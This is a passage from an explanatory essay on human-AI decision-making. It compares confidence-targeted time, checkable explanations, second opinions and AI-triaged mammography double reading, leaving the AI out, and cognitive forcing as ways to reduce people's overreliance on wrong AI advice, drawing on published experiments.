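Forcing only a quarter of the cases keeps the queue short, but someone has to choose the right quarter. Many AI systems can estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, used this estimate to divide a fixed amount of time between cases. Their model starts from the two ways in which a person with AI advice can be right:

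accuracy = (share of right advice × how often people follow it) + (share of wrong advice × how often people reject it)

People given more time are more likely to reject the AI's advice, which helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. The researchers assume that more time never lowers accuracy on cases where the AI's confidence is low and never raises it where confidence is high. Under that assumption, the best plan is to spend the minimum time on high-confidence cases and the rest on low-confidence ones. For example, if half the cases fall into each group and the average is 17.5 seconds per case, people could spend 10 seconds on each high-confidence case and 25 on each low-confidence one. The researchers advise against a minimum of zero because an AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

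This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the experiments matter more than the proof. In the first, 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early, so the wait was imposed, but the AI's prediction was already on the screen. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with the wrong one. People rejected these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they rejected the AI's prediction about 10% of the time, however long they had.

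On these figures, targeting the right cases could save most of the extra time. Spending 15 extra seconds on all 36 cases takes nine minutes and catches about 1.5 more of the planted errors, or roughly six minutes per additional error caught. Spending them only on the eight altered cases would reduce that to about 80 seconds. No real confidence score would pick out those eight perfectly, so the actual saving would be smaller.

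The second experiment tested targeting directly, with 479 people and 40 cases. The AI had only seven of the ten facts, so people had information it lacked. All the groups with AI averaged the same time per case.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when low-confidence advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
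| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the doubtful cases had almost no effect by itself. People caught significantly more errors only when the tool also told them whether the AI's confidence was low or high (p = 0.003), and even then overall accuracy did not rise significantly. No group saw the confidence label with equal time for every case, so the label may account for the whole improvement. If so, showing it would be a much more efficient use of people's time than a longer wait, because reading one word takes hardly any time.

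Giving people more time on doubtful cases without explaining why may even have done some harm. They followed the AI's high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people underestimated the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest answers.

The AI's confidence was also a fairly weak guide to whether it was right. Its high-confidence predictions were right 70% of the time, which means its low-confidence ones were right about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate to encourage them to rely on it. Users given a more accurate description might have needed less help to reject bad advice.

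### Making wrong advice easier to spot

Designers can make the AI's advice easier to check instead of adding a forcing step. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies of this approach, with 731 people recruited through Prolific. In most of the studies, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

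The explanation helped when it made checking the AI's suggestion much easier than doing the task. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. On large mazes, which took much more work to solve alone, it lowered overreliance and raised accuracy. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than a suggestion with no explanation, presumably because tracing them through the maze was nearly as much work as solving it.

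The researchers then made the mistakes hard to miss by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never followed a wrong suggestion. Each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of overreliance may not be zero, but cognitive forcing has not come close to this result. In the meal experiment, overreliance was still 48% with forcing.

People also checked more when they were paid more for solving the task. In the fourth study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved, and they followed wrong advice less often at the higher rate. An organisation that rewards staff for speed might therefore benefit more from changing the reward than from adding a forcing step.

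The last study used effort discounting to put a price on effort. Seventy-six people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) per maze for a drawn route than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones.

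These prices are rough because the paper's formula for adjusting the offers does not keep lowering the price for someone who keeps accepting. After five choices, a person willing to take the explanation at any price would appear to value it at only about 67 credits. The order of preference is probably right, but the amounts may be too small.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also used an unusually favourable task. Their explanations always showed exactly where the AI had gone wrong, and participants could see at a glance that a line through a wall was a mistake. Few real explanations work like this. A list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis, for example, does not reveal that the AI overlooked another one. The researchers had first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text, but stopped early because they saw no large effect. Many participants could skim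 the passage themselves, so the highlighting saved them little.

Quick checks are most promising where a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. A programmer can run tests on AI-written code, and an accountant can see whether a column adds up. Unlike forcing, such a check could also save time compared with ordinary AI help, although the maze studies measured overreliance, not speed.

### Asking a second person

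Having a second person work on a case takes more time than any forcing design, but that person may know things the first doesn't. People took 44 seconds to solve an alien puzzle alone under time pressure, and deciding first added 14 seconds to every puzzle. In the same total time, a second person could therefore work on about one puzzle in three, before counting the time needed to settle disagreements. That would probably be a worse use of the time in this task, because people without AI made so many mistakes that the second person would often have been wrong when the two disagreed.

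*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions in three experiments on Mechanical Turk. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with another worker's. When the other worker usually agreed with the AI, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often, but they also rejected its right answers six points more often. With the AI right 75% of the time, those changes imply about 1.6 fewer right answers per 100, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. By the same figures, a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time.

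Participants also took significantly longer when the second opinion often contradicted the AI. This increase understates the total extra time, because it leaves out the time the other worker had spent forming the opinion.

However, the experiment was a poor test of a competent colleague. The published rates of agreement imply that the best of the three groups of second workers was right about 72% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. The other two were right about 52% and 42% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Participants also did not work very carefully. The median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole experiment, or under nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words.

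A later experiment let people request the second opinion, and only about a third ever did. In the version where the second worker usually agreed with the AI, 31 people asked at least once. Their overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option (p = 0.009), and they did not reject good advice significantly more often. Having the option did not lengthen decisions overall. But people who ask for help may differ from others in ways that matching on traits such as age and education can't remove. They also asked almost as often when the AI was right (47% of the time) as when it was wrong (51%).

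Breast screening offers much stronger evidence, from trained readers and real patients. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and false positives did not rise significantly. The reading workload fell by 44%, which works out at roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

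The radiologists also had the AI's support while reading, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from choosing where to use the second reader. Nor does finding more cancers prove that the screening prevented more harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that cancers appearing between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not significant. Still, MASAI shows that a programme can greatly reduce second readings without finding fewer cancers, if it keeps them for the riskiest scans.

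Another AI could sometimes replace the second person. Lu and colleagues found that people reacted in much the same way when they believed the second opinion came from an AI. Getting an AI's opinion may take almost no human time, but people still have to spend time on disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated an AI as the second reader on 275,900 screening cases. The AI would have cut the human workload by 30–45%, but the share of cases needing someone to settle a disagreement would have risen from 3.3% to 12.3%.

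### Leaving the AI out

Users who decide before seeing the AI's advice already do the whole task unaided, so removing the AI saves the time they spend reviewing it. If they rarely act on the advice, removing it barely changes the results. The veterinary radiologists who decided first would have made nearly the same diagnoses without the AI. But the AI was more accurate than they were, so getting them to use its advice would probably have been better than removing it.

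Working without AI makes most sense when people are about as good as the AI and its errors mislead them. In the second student experiment, people without AI were as accurate overall as those with it. When the AI's low-confidence advice was wrong, people without AI got 61.8% right, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the advice and had the same 25 seconds. The advice must therefore have helped in other cases about as much as it hurt in these. However, people without AI had 25 seconds for every case, while those with it averaged 17.5, so the AI may have saved some time.

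On a small task, friction can make working with AI slower than working alone, as the altered chatbots did on average in the short writing task. But in the meal and alien experiments, people did much worse without AI.

A tool could also hide its advice only when its confidence is low. This is attractive given the student results, where low-confidence predictions were no better than chance. But users may then rely more on the advice that does appear, as they did in the untimed alien puzzles when only some puzzles came with advice.

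### The case for forcing every case

Forcing requires less from an organisation than the alternatives do. Targeting requires an AI whose confidence predicts its mistakes, easy checks require a task with a visible sign of error, and a second opinion requires another competent person. A designer can add a decide-first step to almost any tool without having any of these. Forcing also doesn't depend on users noticing that they need help, and most people in the second-opinion experiment apparently didn't notice.

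Making everyone think first also covers errors the AI makes with high confidence, which get the least time when forcing is targeted by confidence. This helps only if users know enough to catch those errors. In the student experiment, people without AI got only 29.8% of those cases right, so people made to think first would probably have caught few of the errors. In the meal task, by contrast, anyone who knows that rice is high in carbohydrate can correct the AI, however confident it is.

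Forcing and its alternatives can also work together. Lu and colleagues suggest combining forcing with second opinions, so that people think through a disagreement instead of just trusting the AI less. A tool could also ask for an unaided answer only on hard cases, and only from people who habitually overrely on AI. In the alien puzzles, these people gained the most from deciding first.

The extra time may also help people learn, which accuracy on the current case does not measure. Gajos and Mamykina tested people on related meal questions after the AI's help had ended. Deciding first improved answers while the help was available, but people learned no more than they did from just being told whether they were right. Explanations without a recommendation improved both answers and learning. The learning score, roughly the share of possible improvement that people achieved, was 0.34 with these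 explanations and 0.14 with right-or-wrong feedback alone. People who enjoy thinking learned more from the explanations (0.39) than others did (0.26). However, the AI was always right, and the test came within minutes. Newer research suggests that ordinary AI help can leave people less able to solve problems alone. In the larger of two fraction experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had just practised with GPT-5 solved 71% of problems without it, compared with 77% for those who had practised alone (p = 0.019). Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, and those who had asked for hints scored 76%, though people chose for themselves how to use it. The study did not test forcing, and the programming exercises that made novices do some work to get the AI's code had mixed results.

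### Matching the use to the conditions

| Use of the time | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Forcing every case | Wrong advice is common, users can spot it once they think, and there is spare time between cases |
| More time for doubtful cases | The AI's confidence predicts its errors, users know things it doesn't, and the workload is too heavy to slow every case |
| Easier checks | Answers are hard to find but easy to verify, especially when people are busy |
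| A second person | An error costs far more than another look, and the second person is competent and likely to make different mistakes |
| No AI | People do about as well alone, or they need practice for times when the AI is unavailable |

The ability to spot wrong advice matters most, because slowing down cannot help someone who lacks the knowledge to correct the AI. The options for such users are to give them a way to check the AI's answer, send the case to someone who knows more, or accept the answer. Accepting it is reasonable when errors would do little harm, but the risk of serious harm justifies one of the other two.

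When AI errors are serious but rare, there is more reason to use cognitive forcing only on selected cases, because people would otherwise spend almost all of the extra time checking good advice. A heavy workload is another reason to be selective, since extra time on a routine case delays everyone behind it. Learning can justify slower work even when the AI is nearly always right, but trainees can do that work during quiet periods or on old cases, without making anyone wait.
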